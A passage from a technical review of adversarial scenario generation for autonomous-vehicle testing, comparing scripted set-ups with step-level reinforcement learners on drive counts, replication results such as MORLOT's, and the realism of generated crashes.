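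Somebody has to think of adding a second trigger to a script to make a person hesitate, and a tester who does so probably already suspects that the car mishandles people who hesitate. A step-level learner can come across the hesitation without anyone having suggested it.

A script can respond at every step without step-by-step learning. In *STADA* (2026), a method that generates driving tests from formal specifications, a scripted vehicle stays close to the tested car by slowing down when it is ahead and speeding up when it is behind. A learner could set the rule's five parameters (a nominal speed, two gains and two speed limits) before the drive, and the vehicle would still adjust to the car throughout.

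Finer control of an actor requires a larger search space, and Zhong and colleagues suggest looking for a "sweet spot" in this trade-off. In this example, the sweet spot would be six numbers.

The other remedy is to start the pedestrian at the kerb. If the drive begins with the car stationary 6.7 metres away, a single trigger at 2.3 metres reproduces the second half of the crash. If the car instead passes at its full 10 m/s, a trigger at 5 metres produces a much harder collision, again with no time to brake.

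But a rule against spawning within three metres of the route forbids this remedy, because the kerb is only 1.65 metres from the centre of the car's path. Learning to Collide only penalises breaking this rule, but the penalty outweighs the collision bonus, so it also discourages the learner from testing an ordinary person waiting to cross.

In-drive configuration has a similar difficulty. After the first pedestrian makes the car stop, a learner like DeepQTest's could add a second one on the same line. Under DeepQTest's 8-metre rule, the second pedestrian would have to appear more than 4 metres to the side. At 1.5 m/s, they would take over two seconds to reach the car's path, and by then this car would have stopped again.

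### Every reacting drive is also a fixed list of actions

It is tempting to conclude that the steered pedestrian succeeded by watching the car. In a fully predictable simulation, watching the car isn't necessary.

Suppose that the simulator and the driving system are both *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always give the same results, and that every drive starts in the same state $s_0$. Let $f$ be one step of the simulation, with the driving system included, and let the adversary follow a policy $\pi$. Then the drive unfolds as

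$$x_0 = \pi(s_0),\quad s_1 = f(s_0, x_0),\quad x_1 = \pi(s_1),\quad s_2 = f(s_1, x_1),\ \dots$$

Each line of this calculation has only one possible result, so the policy produces the same actions $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_{H-1}$ every time. A tester can record them and discard the policy. Replaying $x_0$ from $s_0$ leads to $s_1$, replaying $x_1$ from there leads to $s_2$, and so on until the same crash. If the policy draws its actions at random, as a Gaussian policy does, the tester records the actions it drew.

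This is a general fact about control. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2014) state in *Real-time Information, Uncertainty and Quantum Feedback Control* that, for any non-quantum system with perfect information, every *feedback* law, which responds to the current state, has an equivalent *open-loop* law, which depends only on time and the starting state.

With a fixed start and no randomness, reacting to the car adds no new failures. The pedestrian at the kerb could follow a fixed list of actions without looking at the car. At ten steps a second, it would walk for 15 steps, stand for about 31, and walk again. Because it can change speed during the drive, this pedestrian can cause a crash that the original one cannot. Observing the car may still help a learner find the right moment to step out with less searching.

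The same reasoning applies to newer adversaries, such as the one in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026), which predicts the traffic again at each timestep and adapts to the tested car. The paper contrasts this with "predefined collision scripts". If the simulation is deterministic, each crash the adversary finds from a given start is also one particular path, which a script could follow.

A learner can also search for the action list directly. Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, call this open-loop reinforcement learning. The learner needs to find only one action per time step, whereas a policy needs an action for every state that might arise. They show that an action list can swing a pendulum upright without feedback, provided nothing disturbs it. Their method assumes a fixed start and deterministic dynamics, and they note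 that an open-loop controller cannot react to unpredictable events.

### Where reacting does help

A fixed list may no longer cause a crash when the starting conditions change. If the car in the kerb example approaches at 8 m/s instead of 10, it stops 10.7 metres from the pedestrian's line and pulls away at 2.5 seconds as before. A pedestrian who follows the old list enters its path at 5.1 seconds, when the car is 4 metres away and travelling at 5.2 m/s. The car needs 2.2 metres to stop, so there is no crash. A pedestrian who instead watches the car and steps out half a second before it arrives is hit at 6.5 m/s.

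A second trigger based on the car's arrival time would also work here, because a trigger is itself a simple reaction. A trigger set at a fixed distance of 2.3 metres would fire slightly late, because the car would cover that distance in under 0.4 seconds, before the pedestrian had reached its path.

Qi and colleagues give a more extreme example. A quantity $x$ follows $\dot{x} = x + u$, so it grows without control, and the controller chooses $u$ to bring it to zero. The feedback law $u = -2x$ works from any starting value, but the equivalent open-loop law works only if the assumed starting value is exactly right. Under the open-loop law, an initial error of $\varepsilon$ grows to $\varepsilon e^t$, about 150 times its original size after five units of time. Traffic need not be this unstable, but a list that depends on half-second timing also tolerates little error.

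*Approximation of risk-averse optimal feedback control* (2025) reports the same pattern in another setting. Its feedback control matches the optimal one along the optimal path, and in numerical experiments it performed much better than the best open-loop control when the starting conditions were changed.

A single network can cover many starting conditions without observing the car. Koren and Kochenderfer trained one on a continuous range of starts. The pedestrian began 2 to 6 metres from the centre of the car's lane and walked at up to 2 m/s, while the car was about 26 to 44 metres away and travelling at 8 to 14 m/s. The network received these starting values and its own previous action, but not the car's current position. This works because the simulation is deterministic, so the starting values and the actions so far determine where everything is.

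They divided the range into 32 regions and compared the network with methods that search from one start at a time. The table shows how many collisions each method found.

| Method | Regions with a collision, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Tree search, run at each centre point | 21 |
| Earlier network, trained separately for each centre point | 29 |
| New type of network, trained separately for each centre point | 30 |
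| One network for all starts, tested at the centre points | 25 |
| One network for all starts, tested across each region | 32 |

The last row comes from a more generous test, because Koren and Kochenderfer sampled many starts in each region and kept the best result. At the centre points alone, the general network found fewer collisions than the specialized ones. However, the general network's most likely crash was not at any of the 32 centre points, so a search of only those points would have missed it.

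Randomness is the other case where reacting helps, because knowing the starting state is then not enough to plan the best actions in advance. Murphy gives a small example with two decisions, "up" or "down". Choosing "down" first guarantees a reward of 20. Choosing "up" first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In one, a second "up" earns 30 and "down" earns nothing, and in the other the rewards are swapped. Any fixed list of actions that begins with "up" therefore earns 15 on average, so the best list begins with "down" and earns 20. A policy that bases its second action on the state reached can begin with "up" and always earn 30.

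*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) describes a route with one of two passages blocked. A planner restricted to fixed lists of actions can evaluate "enter, then left" and "enter, then right", but not "enter, then take whichever side is open". An adversarial vehicle on a fixed path has the same limitation if the tested car sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. The vehicle has to commit to blocking one side, and half the time it may block the wrong one.

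An adversary may also know too little about the driving software to prepare a list. In *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020) developed a method that adapts to an unfamiliar controller's commands during a single run. They used it to generate wind against a simulated drone.

### Failures that depend on the surroundings

Some failures are out of reach however well an actor moves. Take the original pedestrian again, with one trigger at 20 metres and no stop at the kerb. If the road is wet enough to halve the car's braking to 3 m/s², its stopping distance becomes

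$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 3} \approx 21.7\ \text{m}$$

The car reaches the pedestrian's line after about 2.8 seconds, still travelling at 3.2 m/s. By then the pedestrian has covered 1.2 metres of a 1.8-metre path, so the car hits them. Changing one road setting has turned the failed test into a crash. The crash exposes a different fault, which controlling the pedestrian step by step on a dry road cannot reveal: the car does not slow down when the road is slippery.

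The methods that Zhong and colleagues reviewed divide in this way. All five works that control actors at every step vary only the actors' movements. The others vary many more features between them, including:

- the curvature, slope and friction of the road, or the whole road network;
- the number, type and colour of vehicles, and even the colour of a pedestrian's clothes;
- the positions of stop signs and speed-limit signs;
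- rain, fog, snow and the angle of the sun.

Several scenario settings, such as weather and vehicle colour, affect whether the tested car recognizes what is in front of it. An adversary that controls only a vehicle's acceleration cannot expose the car's failure to detect vehicles of a certain colour in fog. The division between the two approaches is partly a design choice, since a step-level learner could also control the rain, but choosing a new road layout or vehicle colour several times a second makes little sense. Some step-level methods also reach failures that ordinary set-ups do not, such as those caused by a sequence of small sensor errors that misleads the car about a pedestrian's position.

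Zhong and colleagues found no work that varied temporary changes to the road. They suggest that a construction site in the middle of a highway could make a car misjudge its position, because its lidar readings would no longer match its stored map. DeepQTest, which came later, includes traffic cones and damaged roads.

Recent descriptions of the space of possible tests mostly cover the car's surroundings. *AgentDrive* (2026) defines a scenario by seven properties, including road layout, environmental conditions and traffic density, but reduces a driver's behaviour to a label such as "distracted" or "aggressive". *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines 21 driving behaviours with six layers of conditions, including weather, lighting and road friction. In those tests, the conditions also affect what counts as a failure. For example, the car needs a longer time to collision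 to pass in poor visibility.

The number of vehicles can matter more than how any of them moves. *STCLocker* (2025) searches for deadlocks, in which several cars block one another and none can continue. The same driving software controls all of these cars, and the test sets only each car's starting position, destination and departure time. A deadlock can occur without a hostile driver if the timing brings several copies of the tested car to the same place.

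## How many simulated drives each approach needs

A learner that steers a pedestrian at every step can produce crashes that it could not produce by setting four numbers for a cyclist before the drive. However, it has to find out which of its hundreds of decisions matter, and each attempt requires a simulated drive. A drive can take minutes in a detailed simulator, so whether a method is practical often depends on how many drives it needs.

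### What the theory predicts

*Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) analyses a simplified version of policy-gradient learning. In each drive, the program follows its current policy except at one randomly chosen step, where it adds a small random change to the action. It uses the result to estimate how the policy should change. Because it tested only one of the $H$ steps, it multiplies the estimate by $H$, which also multiplies the noise.

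They measure progress by the squared gradient of the expected reward. This is zero when no small change to the policy would help. After $T$ drives, its average is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H\sqrt{p}}{T^{1/4}}$$

where $p$ is the number of values in each action. To push this below a target $\epsilon$, the program needs at most on the order of

$$T \sim \frac{p^2H^4}{\epsilon^4}$$

drives. For a learner that picks four numbers once, $p = 4$ and $H = 1$, so $p^2H^4$ is 16. For one that picks two accelerations at each of 100 steps, it is $2^2 \times 100^4$, or 400 million. The second figure is 25 million times the first.

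No real step-level learner needs 25 million times as many drives. The formula gives an upper bound, so the program in the proof may need fewer. That program also wastes data, because it changes only one action per drive and uses each result only once. An actor-critic learner varies its action at every step, and its critic can credit a good action long before the drive ends. A reward that depends on distance or time headway gives useful feedback at every step. DQN also stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly.

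The proof assumes that the future reward changes smoothly with each action. A collision bonus breaks that assumption in a deterministic simulator, because a tiny change in acceleration can turn a near miss into a crash. Testers are looking for crashes, and a policy can reach a zero gradient without ever causing one. A search can also find a crash long before its policy converges.

### When varying actions is the better choice

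The alternative in Vemula and colleagues' comparison is to vary the policy's weights. The program runs whole drives with slightly different weights and moves towards those that scored better. Vemula and colleagues call this exploration in "parameter space", meaning the policy's weights, not scenario parameters such as a trigger distance. With $d$ weights and some randomness in the simulation, the bound is of the order of $d^2/\epsilon^3$ and does not include the horizon.

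In a companion paper, Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2020), in *Exploration in Action Space*, give a simple rule. Varying the actions is better when the policy needs more weights than the number of values in an action times the horizon:

$$d > pH$$

Almost any neural network meets this condition when the learner makes one decision with four values, so REINFORCE is a reasonable choice for Learning to Collide. For the pedestrian with two accelerations and 100 steps, the threshold is 200 weights. Setting the two upper bounds from the 2019 paper equal gives a stricter condition, $d > pH^2/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, which would require at least 20,000 weights if $\epsilon$ is no more than 1.

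Their experiments suggest that the simple rule is more accurate. In one, the policy had 100 weights and a single control value, and the horizon ranged from 10 to 160. The simple rule predicts that varying the weights should start to need fewer samples than REINFORCE at a horizon of 100, while the stricter condition puts the change at 10 or below. REINFORCE was consistently better up to a horizon of 40 and needed more samples only at 160, although its results there varied a lot between random seeds. A longer horizon made learning harder, but much less than $H^4$ would suggest.

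Another experiment tested the one-decision case by training a network with 21,840 weights to recognize handwritten digits. The network gave one answer per image, and its only feedback was whether that answer was right. REINFORCE clearly beat a method that varied the weights.

### Counting the drives

Ding and colleagues trained Learning to Collide for at most 100 rounds of 16 drives, or 1,600 drives in total across all ten training routes. The policy needed no further training for new routes.

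Their grid search had to start again for each route, and how many drives that took depends on how one reads the "steps" they print for the four parameters: 4, 3, 20 and 10. If these are numbers of values, as the count of 2,400 set-ups in the previous section assumed, the grid is smaller than if they are step sizes. The permitted ranges are 100 and 18 metres for the position, 360 degrees for the orientation and 40 metres for the trigger distance. Steps of 4 metres, 3 metres, 20 degrees and 10 metres would give

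$$25 \times 6 \times 18 \times 4 = 10{,}800$$

set-ups. Step sizes seem the more natural reading, since four values would leave gaps of 25 metres or more along the longer axis. Ten routes would then take 108,000 drives at a single target speed, or 24,000 on the other reading. A tester who only wants one crash per route can stop much earlier, of course, and a completed grid also gives a map of the safe set-ups, which the policy doesn't.

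Totals for the other methods are harder to compare because some papers report steps or decisions instead of drives. The table shows these counts converted to drives where possible.

| Learner | Decisions per drive | Training drives | What the training covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | 1 | At most 1,600 | Ten routes, a range of speeds |
| Pedestrian crossing, by Karunakaran and colleagues | 1 | About 1,500 before the reward levels off | One crossing |
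| DeepQTest | About 4 once trained | Roughly 10,000 or fewer | One reward and one weather setting |
| Pedestrian stress test, with deep learning | Up to 100 | At least 8,000 | One starting position |
| Lead vehicle, by Kuutti and colleagues | Up to 7,500 | 50,000 | One tested network |

DeepQTest's figure comes from its 40,000 training decisions. Early drives probably lasted longer than four decisions, so the true number is likely lower. The figure for the pedestrian stress test is 800,000 simulator steps divided by the maximum of 100 steps per drive.

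The totals rise with the horizon, from under 2,000 to 50,000, but the horizon isn't the only difference between the studies. Learning to Collide tested a car that ignored other road users. Kuutti and colleagues fixed their training length in advance, and their adversary caused thousands of collisions with one network during training, so a tester who wanted a single crash could have stopped far sooner. The starting position also has a large effect. With the same car and 100 steps per drive, a single tree search in the pedestrian stress test needed an average of at least 185 drives when the pedestrian started 4 metres from the lane's centre and 49,000 when the distance was 2 metres.

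The time needed to simulate a drive also varies. At five minutes each, 1,600 drives take about five and a half days on one machine, 8,000 take four weeks, and 50,000 take nearly six months. A simulator that tracks only positions and speeds, without rendering camera images, can run a drive much faster.

*Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes a step-level learner that explores in a simulator that takes little compute, moves to an accurate one when it knows enough about the situation, and passes what it learns there back to the first. The test case was an adversary chasing another agent on a four-by-four grid, so it is little guide to the savings to expect with a real driving system.

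### MORLOT: a step-level learner with about 48 drives

In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) gave their step-level learner, MORLOT, far fewer drives than any in the table. Each run had four hours in CARLA, and a simulation took about five minutes on average, so there was time for about 48 drives.

The tested system was TransFuser, a neural network that drives using a camera and a lidar. MORLOT makes one small change at each simulator step, up to 2,500 per drive. For example, it can change the throttle of the vehicle in front by 0.1 or its steering by 0.01. It can also adjust a pedestrian's movement, the rain, the fog and the light.

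MORLOT searches for ways to make the car break six requirements, such as staying in its lane, not hitting the vehicle in front and reaching its destination in time. It keeps a separate Q-table for each requirement. At every step, it follows the table for the unbroken requirement that just had the highest reward, because the car should be closest to breaking that one.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared MORLOT with random changes and with two evolutionary searches, which fix the whole sequence of changes before the drive starts. They ran each method ten times on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. MORLOT made TransFuser violate significantly more requirements on all three. It made TransFuser hit the vehicle in front in every run on the straight road and the left turn, which none of the other methods did. The evolutionary searches did no better than random changes.

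### Measuring collisions the same way

In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random changes on the same three roads and with the same four-hour budget, running each method 20 times. They found that a setting in the code had determined the result.

When two objects touch in the simulator, the measured distance between them usually stays slightly above zero. For MORLOT, the code set the distance to zero whenever a collision sensor detected contact. For random testing, the default setting ignored the sensors and recorded a collision only if the measured distance reached zero, so it missed many crashes. Giamattei and colleagues ran random testing with and without the sensors. The table shows the average number of violations per run.

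| Road | MORLOT | Random, sensors counted | Random, sensors ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Giamattei and colleagues reproduced MORLOT's original advantage over random testing when they ignored the sensors, but when they counted them, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in how many requirements they broke and how quickly. The same setting may also have affected the evolutionary searches, which recorded no collisions with the vehicle in front in any run. Giamattei and colleagues did not rerun those searches, so MORLOT's original advantage over them is now doubtful too.

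They give two reasons why MORLOT learned so little. A Q-table helps only if the learner meets the same state again. MORLOT's state has 19 variables, and the code joined their values into one label, so a difference of a few centimetres created a new row. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which means the learner rarely saw a state twice.

The other problem was how MORLOT chose between requirements. After breaking the easy ones, it used the rest of its budget trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. The reward for this was fairly high because the car often drove near such objects, but it never hit one in any run.

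### DQN beats random testing on two roads out of three

Giamattei and colleagues then simplified the problem to a single aim, a collision with the vehicle in front, and replaced the table with DQN, whose neural network can treat similar states alike. They kept the four-hour budget and the 20 runs. They also ran the table-based learner with the same single aim, and it still did no better than random testing.

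On the straight road and the right turn, DQN caused about twice as many collisions as random testing. The two performed alike for about the first 50 minutes, because DQN was still choosing many of its actions at random. On the straight road, DQN then reached its first collision about an hour earlier than random testing on average, and it needed less than half the budget to match random testing's total. But on the left turn, DQN caused significantly fewer collisions than random testing.

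The difference comes from the reward and the position of an obstacle. At every step, the learner receives the inverse of the distance between the two vehicles, and a collision adds a reward of 1,000,000. Collisions are rare, so training mostly favours staying close to the tested car. The learner learned to do this by steering the vehicle in front round towards the car.

On the straight road and the right turn, steering like this drove the vehicle into roadside obstacles. It got stuck with its tail in the tested car's lane, and TransFuser hit it. The left turn begins almost immediately, with an obstacle directly ahead of the starting point, so a vehicle that keeps going straight hits the obstacle and blocks the lane. Random testing does this most of the time, because only 4 of its 17 actions affect the vehicle, and they tend to cancel out. DQN missed this crash, the easiest one to cause on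 that road, because it steered away from the obstacle to get closer to the tested car.

In all of these crashes, TransFuser fails to avoid a vehicle that has stopped partly in its lane. A learner that chooses only the set-up could put a stationary vehicle there with three numbers, two for its position and one for its orientation. Nobody has tested this, but finding this failure does not obviously require up to 2,500 decisions.

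Giamattei and colleagues recommend several changes, two of which reduce the number of decisions the learner makes. One is to hold each action for several simulator steps before choosing again, as DeepCollision does. The other is to have the learner choose manoeuvres, such as a lane change, and leave the steering to a conventional controller. They also suggest describing positions relative to the tested car, so that what the learner discovers on one stretch of road also applies further along.

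### Five decisions per drive

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, used a design much like the one Giamattei and colleagues recommend. Their learner does in-drive configuration with a horizon of 5, meaning it makes five decisions per drive. Each decision is a command for one of two vehicles to keep its lane, change lane to the left or right, accelerate, slow down or brake hard. The simulator's autopilot or a simple control rule carries out the command. They trained each learner for 1,200 drives, or 6,000 decisions, against InterFuser in CARLA.

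The study compares two ways of making a car break two requirements in the same drive, for example by coming too close to another vehicle and failing to finish its route. One learner uses DQN with the average of the two rewards. The other keeps the rewards separate and learns a policy that works for any weighting of them. Both significantly outperformed random testing in a pilot study, so Wu and colleagues left it out of the main experiment. In that experiment, the learner with separate rewards tended to produce more violations and a wider variety of scenarios, while the one with the averaged reward produced more severe violations.

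The learner had about 25 times as many drives as MORLOT, used a neural network instead of a table, and tested a different car, so its success against random testing may not be due to the short horizon. Training a separate learner for every combination of the experiment's six roads and ten pairs of requirements would take 72,000 drives per method.

### Dense reinforcement learning: training only on the steps that matter

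A step-level learner can also keep control at every step while ignoring most steps in training. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach because traffic is usually uneventful. If no crash could happen within the next second or so, whatever the surrounding vehicles do, the learner's action at that moment provides very little information about how to cause one. These steps still add noise to ordinary policy-gradient training.

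Feng and colleagues' method estimates at each step how likely a crash is within a short time. It removes the steps with no such risk from the training data and joins the remaining ones, so the reward for a crash passes directly from one dangerous moment to the one before. They prove that this greatly reduces the noise in the policy gradient without biasing it.

In one experiment, the learner controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the tested car, choosing from 33 actions for each vehicle every tenth of a second. It received 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise. To train on only the dangerous steps, the method removed 80.5% of the drives completely and 99.3% of all steps. If every drive had 200 steps, the remaining drives would have kept about seven steps each. With the same learning algorithm and reward, training on all the data made no progress, while training on the dangerous steps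 alone raised the crash rate.

With this method, the learner needs fewer drives because it learns more from each one. The drives are no shorter, since the simulator still has to run the uneventful parts. The method depends on recognizing dangerous moments correctly. If a vehicle blocks an escape route long before the crash, training may discard the action that made the crash possible.

Feng and colleagues report that their method makes it 1,000 to 100,000 times faster to estimate how often a car crashes in ordinary traffic. They train the surrounding vehicles to drive normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre only at selected moments. They then weight each crash by how likely the same events would be in real traffic, a technique called *importance sampling*.

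On a simulated two-lane highway, estimating the crash rate to a set precision with trained traffic took about 91,000 test drives of 400 metres each. Ordinary traffic would have required 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. The 91,000 drives do not include training, but the same trained traffic also worked unchanged for a second driving model.

For someone who only wants to find failures, the crash rates are more useful. The car crashed in about 1 in 6.3 million drives in ordinary traffic and 1 in 310 in the trained traffic, which is about 20,000 times as often. But every adversary in this field causes crashes more often than ordinary traffic does, so the figure doesn't show that step-level control needs fewer drives than a well-chosen set-up.

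### What a trained generator yields

Once training is over, the important measure is how many of the generated scenarios end in a crash. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared Learning to Collide with three other ways of generating scenarios in CARLA, on eight types of traffic situation with ten routes each. AdvSim changes the paths of surrounding vehicles using Bayesian optimization. Carla Scenario Generator combines hand-written rules with grid search. Adversarial Trajectory Optimization also changes paths, but it keeps them plausible with constraints and searches using a swarm of candidate solutions, adjusting each one based on the others' results.

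| Method | Average collision rate | Collision rate with an obstacle after a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to Collide | 49% | 14% |
| AdvSim | 62% | 35% |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 67% | 63% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73% | 31% |

Learning to Collide had the lowest average. It did particularly badly in the right-hand column, the situation it was designed for. One likely reason is that the tested car was now driven by a policy trained by reinforcement learning that could detect a vehicle in front, whereas the earlier car simply followed a route. Xu and colleagues also had to adapt the method to seven situations it wasn't designed for.

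These rates don't include the drives that each method spent searching. At a collision rate of 49%, a crash takes about two drives on average, and at 73% it takes about 1.4. That difference is negligible compared with more than a thousand training drives, unless the tester wants a large collection of crashes.

The collision rates from the later cyclist experiment by Ding and colleagues, 9% for random set-ups and 97% for the policy after about a thousand training drives, give a rough break-even point. A tester using random set-ups could expect the first crash after about 11 drives. Leaving aside any crashes during training, the two methods have caused the same number of crashes after $N$ drives when

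$$0.09N = 0.97(N - 1000)$$

which gives $N \approx 1{,}100$. By then each has found about 100 crashes. Anyone who needs fewer than that from such a weak driver should sample at random. Training pays off sooner, relative to random testing, when the driving system is good enough that random set-ups almost never cause a crash, provided that near misses still give the learner something to follow.

### No direct comparison on equal terms

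No published experiment appears to have tested the same driving system, with the same number of drives, using both a learner that chooses the set-up and one that acts at every step. Each existing comparison falls short of this. The evolutionary methods compared with MORLOT fixed everything before the drive and had the same four hours. But they had to fill in a sequence of up to 2,500 changes instead of choosing a handful of parameters, and the way the code counted collisions may have put them at a disadvantage. SafeBench includes Learning to Collide, but none of the three methods it is compared with is a step-level learner. Cai and colleagues compared their step-level adversary with Learning to Collide, but they limited Learning to Collide to choosing starting positions, and they measured variety.

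A fair experiment would give both learners the same car, routes and collision detector, and the same fixed number of drives, including any used for tuning. It would repeat the training with different random seeds, because both kinds of learner can settle on one type of crash. It would also need two random baselines, one that samples set-ups and one that samples actions during the drive, because random choices can do well without any learning. On the left turn in Giamattei and colleagues' study, random actions did well largely because they left the vehicle going straight ahead, into an obstacle.

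## How realistic the generated scenarios are

A search that causes a crash in nine out of ten drives is of little use if none of those crashes could happen on a real road. "Realistic" can mean four different things, and a scenario can be realistic in one sense but not in another.

- *Physical possibility*: could a real vehicle or person move like this? A car that spins in place could not.
- *Human behaviour*: would a person act like this? A pedestrian can run into the side of a stationary car, but hardly anyone does.
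- *Likelihood*: how often does the situation arise? A child who runs out between parked cars is behaving like a child, but most drives don't include one.
- *Avoidability*: could a competent driver have prevented the crash? If the child appears two metres from the bumper of a fast car, nobody could.

An unlikely crash can still be worth fixing. A crash that no driver could have avoided says very little about the driving software.

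### Bad placements and bad behaviour

A learner that chooses a set-up can produce an unrealistic scenario when it places an actor, for example by putting a truck where the tested car already is. DeepQTest's placement rules forbid the worst placements, and Learning to Collide's three-metre penalty discourages them. A script then moves the actor in an ordinary way. The movement is physically possible but not always humanlike, since a scripted cyclist doesn't brake when a car fails to give way.

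People choose where a steered actor starts, so its starting position is usually sensible. Its behaviour becomes unrealistic later, when the learner learns that ramming or blocking the tested car brings more reward than driving normally. In the replication of MORLOT, for example, the vehicle in front learned to turn round towards the tested car.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* describes similar problems in methods that generate whole paths, where vehicles spin in place or make impossible turns to intercept the tested car. It scores several generators with a penalty for physically implausible movement. Against a car that replayed a recorded path, GOOSE, which uses reinforcement learning, had a penalty of 21.3, while the others had penalties between 2.0 and 5.6. A rule-based attacker had a penalty of 113.7 against a car that could react, so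 learning isn't the only cause of implausible movement.

The paper's own generator, SAGE, has a setting that makes its scenarios more aggressive but less realistic. Raising it from 0 to 0.5 increased the success rate of attacks against the replayed car from 16% to 50%, while the penalty for unnatural behaviour rose only from 0.33 to 0.48. Raising it to 1 increased the success rate to 76% but roughly tripled the penalty, to 1.43.

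### Fog and a reversing vehicle

*Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning* (Cho and Behl, 2020) describes two experiments on Apollo in the LGSVL simulator. In both, another vehicle started across a crossroads from Apollo and drove towards it. An actor-critic learner received 100 points for a collision and otherwise the inverse of the time to collision.

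In one experiment, the learner could change the weather, the time of day, and the other vehicle's position and speed at every time step. The learner set the fog to 100%. Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped, so there was no crash. Cho and Behl consider stopping a logically correct response, but add that a sudden stop could cause other vehicles to hit the car.

Real fog can hide a traffic light, but it doesn't suddenly fill a junction. The learner here acted at every step, but a tester could also set dense fog before the drive. Limiting a learner to configuring the scenario beforehand therefore does not prevent this kind of exploit.

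In the other experiment, the learner controlled only the vehicle's speed between fixed waypoints, but the speed could be negative. The vehicle moved out of Apollo's path, so Apollo marked it "ignore" and drove on. The vehicle then waited until Apollo was right behind it and reversed into Apollo, which detected the backward movement too late.

Cars can reverse, but few drivers would lie in wait like this. The reward encouraged it, because Cho and Behl calculate time to collision from the absolute difference in speed:

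$$r = \frac{|v_{\text{other}} - v_{\text{Apollo}}|}{\text{distance}}$$

Suppose Apollo is travelling at 5 m/s, 10 metres behind the other vehicle. If that vehicle also drives forward at 5 m/s, the reward is 0. If it reverses at 5 m/s, the reward is 1. The reward is also 1 if the vehicle speeds away at 15 m/s, even though this poses no danger.

A minimum speed of zero would have prevented this crash, but it would also exclude scenarios in which a driver backs out of a parking space. The experiments show that a learner can exploit both the surroundings and an actor's movement, but they don't show how often it will, because each produced only one example and no collision rate.

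### Favouring likely scenarios

One way to make scenarios more realistic is to reward the generator for producing probable ones. Adaptive stress testing rewards each movement an actor makes according to how probable it is. In their later cyclist experiment, Ding and colleagues instead rewarded probable whole set-ups, using probabilities learned from recorded junction traffic. Their generator then concentrated on more ordinary cyclists, whereas without these probabilities it included some travelling in the opposite direction to real ones.

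Because the formula adds probability to risk, a scenario in which a collision with a cyclist is certain keeps a high weight even if it never occurs in real traffic. A common scenario with a harmless cyclist also gets some weight. If the two terms were multiplied, a scenario would need to be both dangerous and plausible to get a high weight.

The probability also describes only how the cyclist starts, not the encounter with the car. A cyclist may start from a common place at a common speed and then ride into the side of a car without slowing down.

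Stress testing can also leave unrealistic behaviour largely unpenalised. It penalises unusual accelerations, but a pedestrian can walk steadily into a stationary car with hardly any acceleration.

### Rewarding crashes that are the car's fault

Corso and colleagues introduced reward augmentation in 2019 because stress testing kept finding crashes like this. They made two changes to the reward and tested them separately.

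One change uses the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). At each step, the program checks whether the car and the pedestrian are dangerously close both along the road and across it. If they are, the car must respond properly, for example by braking at no less than 0.7 g (about 7 m/s²). A collision counts as a failure only if the share of steps with an improper response, $f_{\text{imp}}$, exceeds a threshold. A drive that ends without such a failure receives

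$$R = -\alpha - \beta f_{\text{imp}}$$

The sign before $\beta$ appears to be wrong. With the constants from the original stress test, $\alpha = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1{,}000$, a drive with improper responses at half its steps scores −10,500, and one with none scores −10,000. The score is meant to lead the search towards improper driving, so the term should be positive.

Corso and colleagues trained one policy with the original reward and one with the new reward, at a crossing with a single pedestrian. They then sampled 1,000 action sequences from each. With the original reward, the car was not at fault in most collisions. With the new one, every collision involved some improper driving, and in most, the car responded improperly at more than a quarter of the steps.

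In one of the new collisions, the car did not stop for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it. The car was clearly at fault, but sensor noise caused the failure, and the learner controls that noise. A developer would still have to check whether a real sensor makes errors of that size.

The other change rewards crashes more when their paths differ from those already found. Corso and colleagues used tree search to test it with two cars and two pedestrians. The table classifies the 25 failures each version returned, where a failure means coming too close, even without contact.

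| Type of failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Car causes a conflict with a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Pedestrian causes a conflict with a car | 25 | 15 |
| Second car follows the first too closely | 0 | 6 |

The cars caused ten of the 25 failures under the new reward, compared with none before. Pedestrians still caused most of them, because the reward for variety does not depend on who is at fault and only makes the search move on from the easiest failure. Corso and colleagues left combining the two changes to future work.

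### ScenePilot: staying where escape is still possible

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ScenePilot*, check whether the tested car can still escape while the adversary is driving, rather than assigning blame afterwards. Their step-level learner uses two scores. One estimates the risk of a collision, and the other, $\sigma$, measures whether braking and steering could still prevent it:

$$\sigma = 1 - \sqrt{\left(\frac{[d_x - g_x - l_x]_+}{d_x}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{[d_y - g_y - l_y]_+}{d_y}\right)^2}$$

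The $x$ direction runs along the tested car and the $y$ direction runs across it. For each direction, $d$ is the distance the vehicles need if they brake as hard as they can, $g$ is the actual gap, and $l$ is the extra room the car could gain by moving sideways, or along the road, before impact. $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. A score of 1 means there is enough room, and Ruan and colleagues treat a score below 0 as an unavoidable collision.

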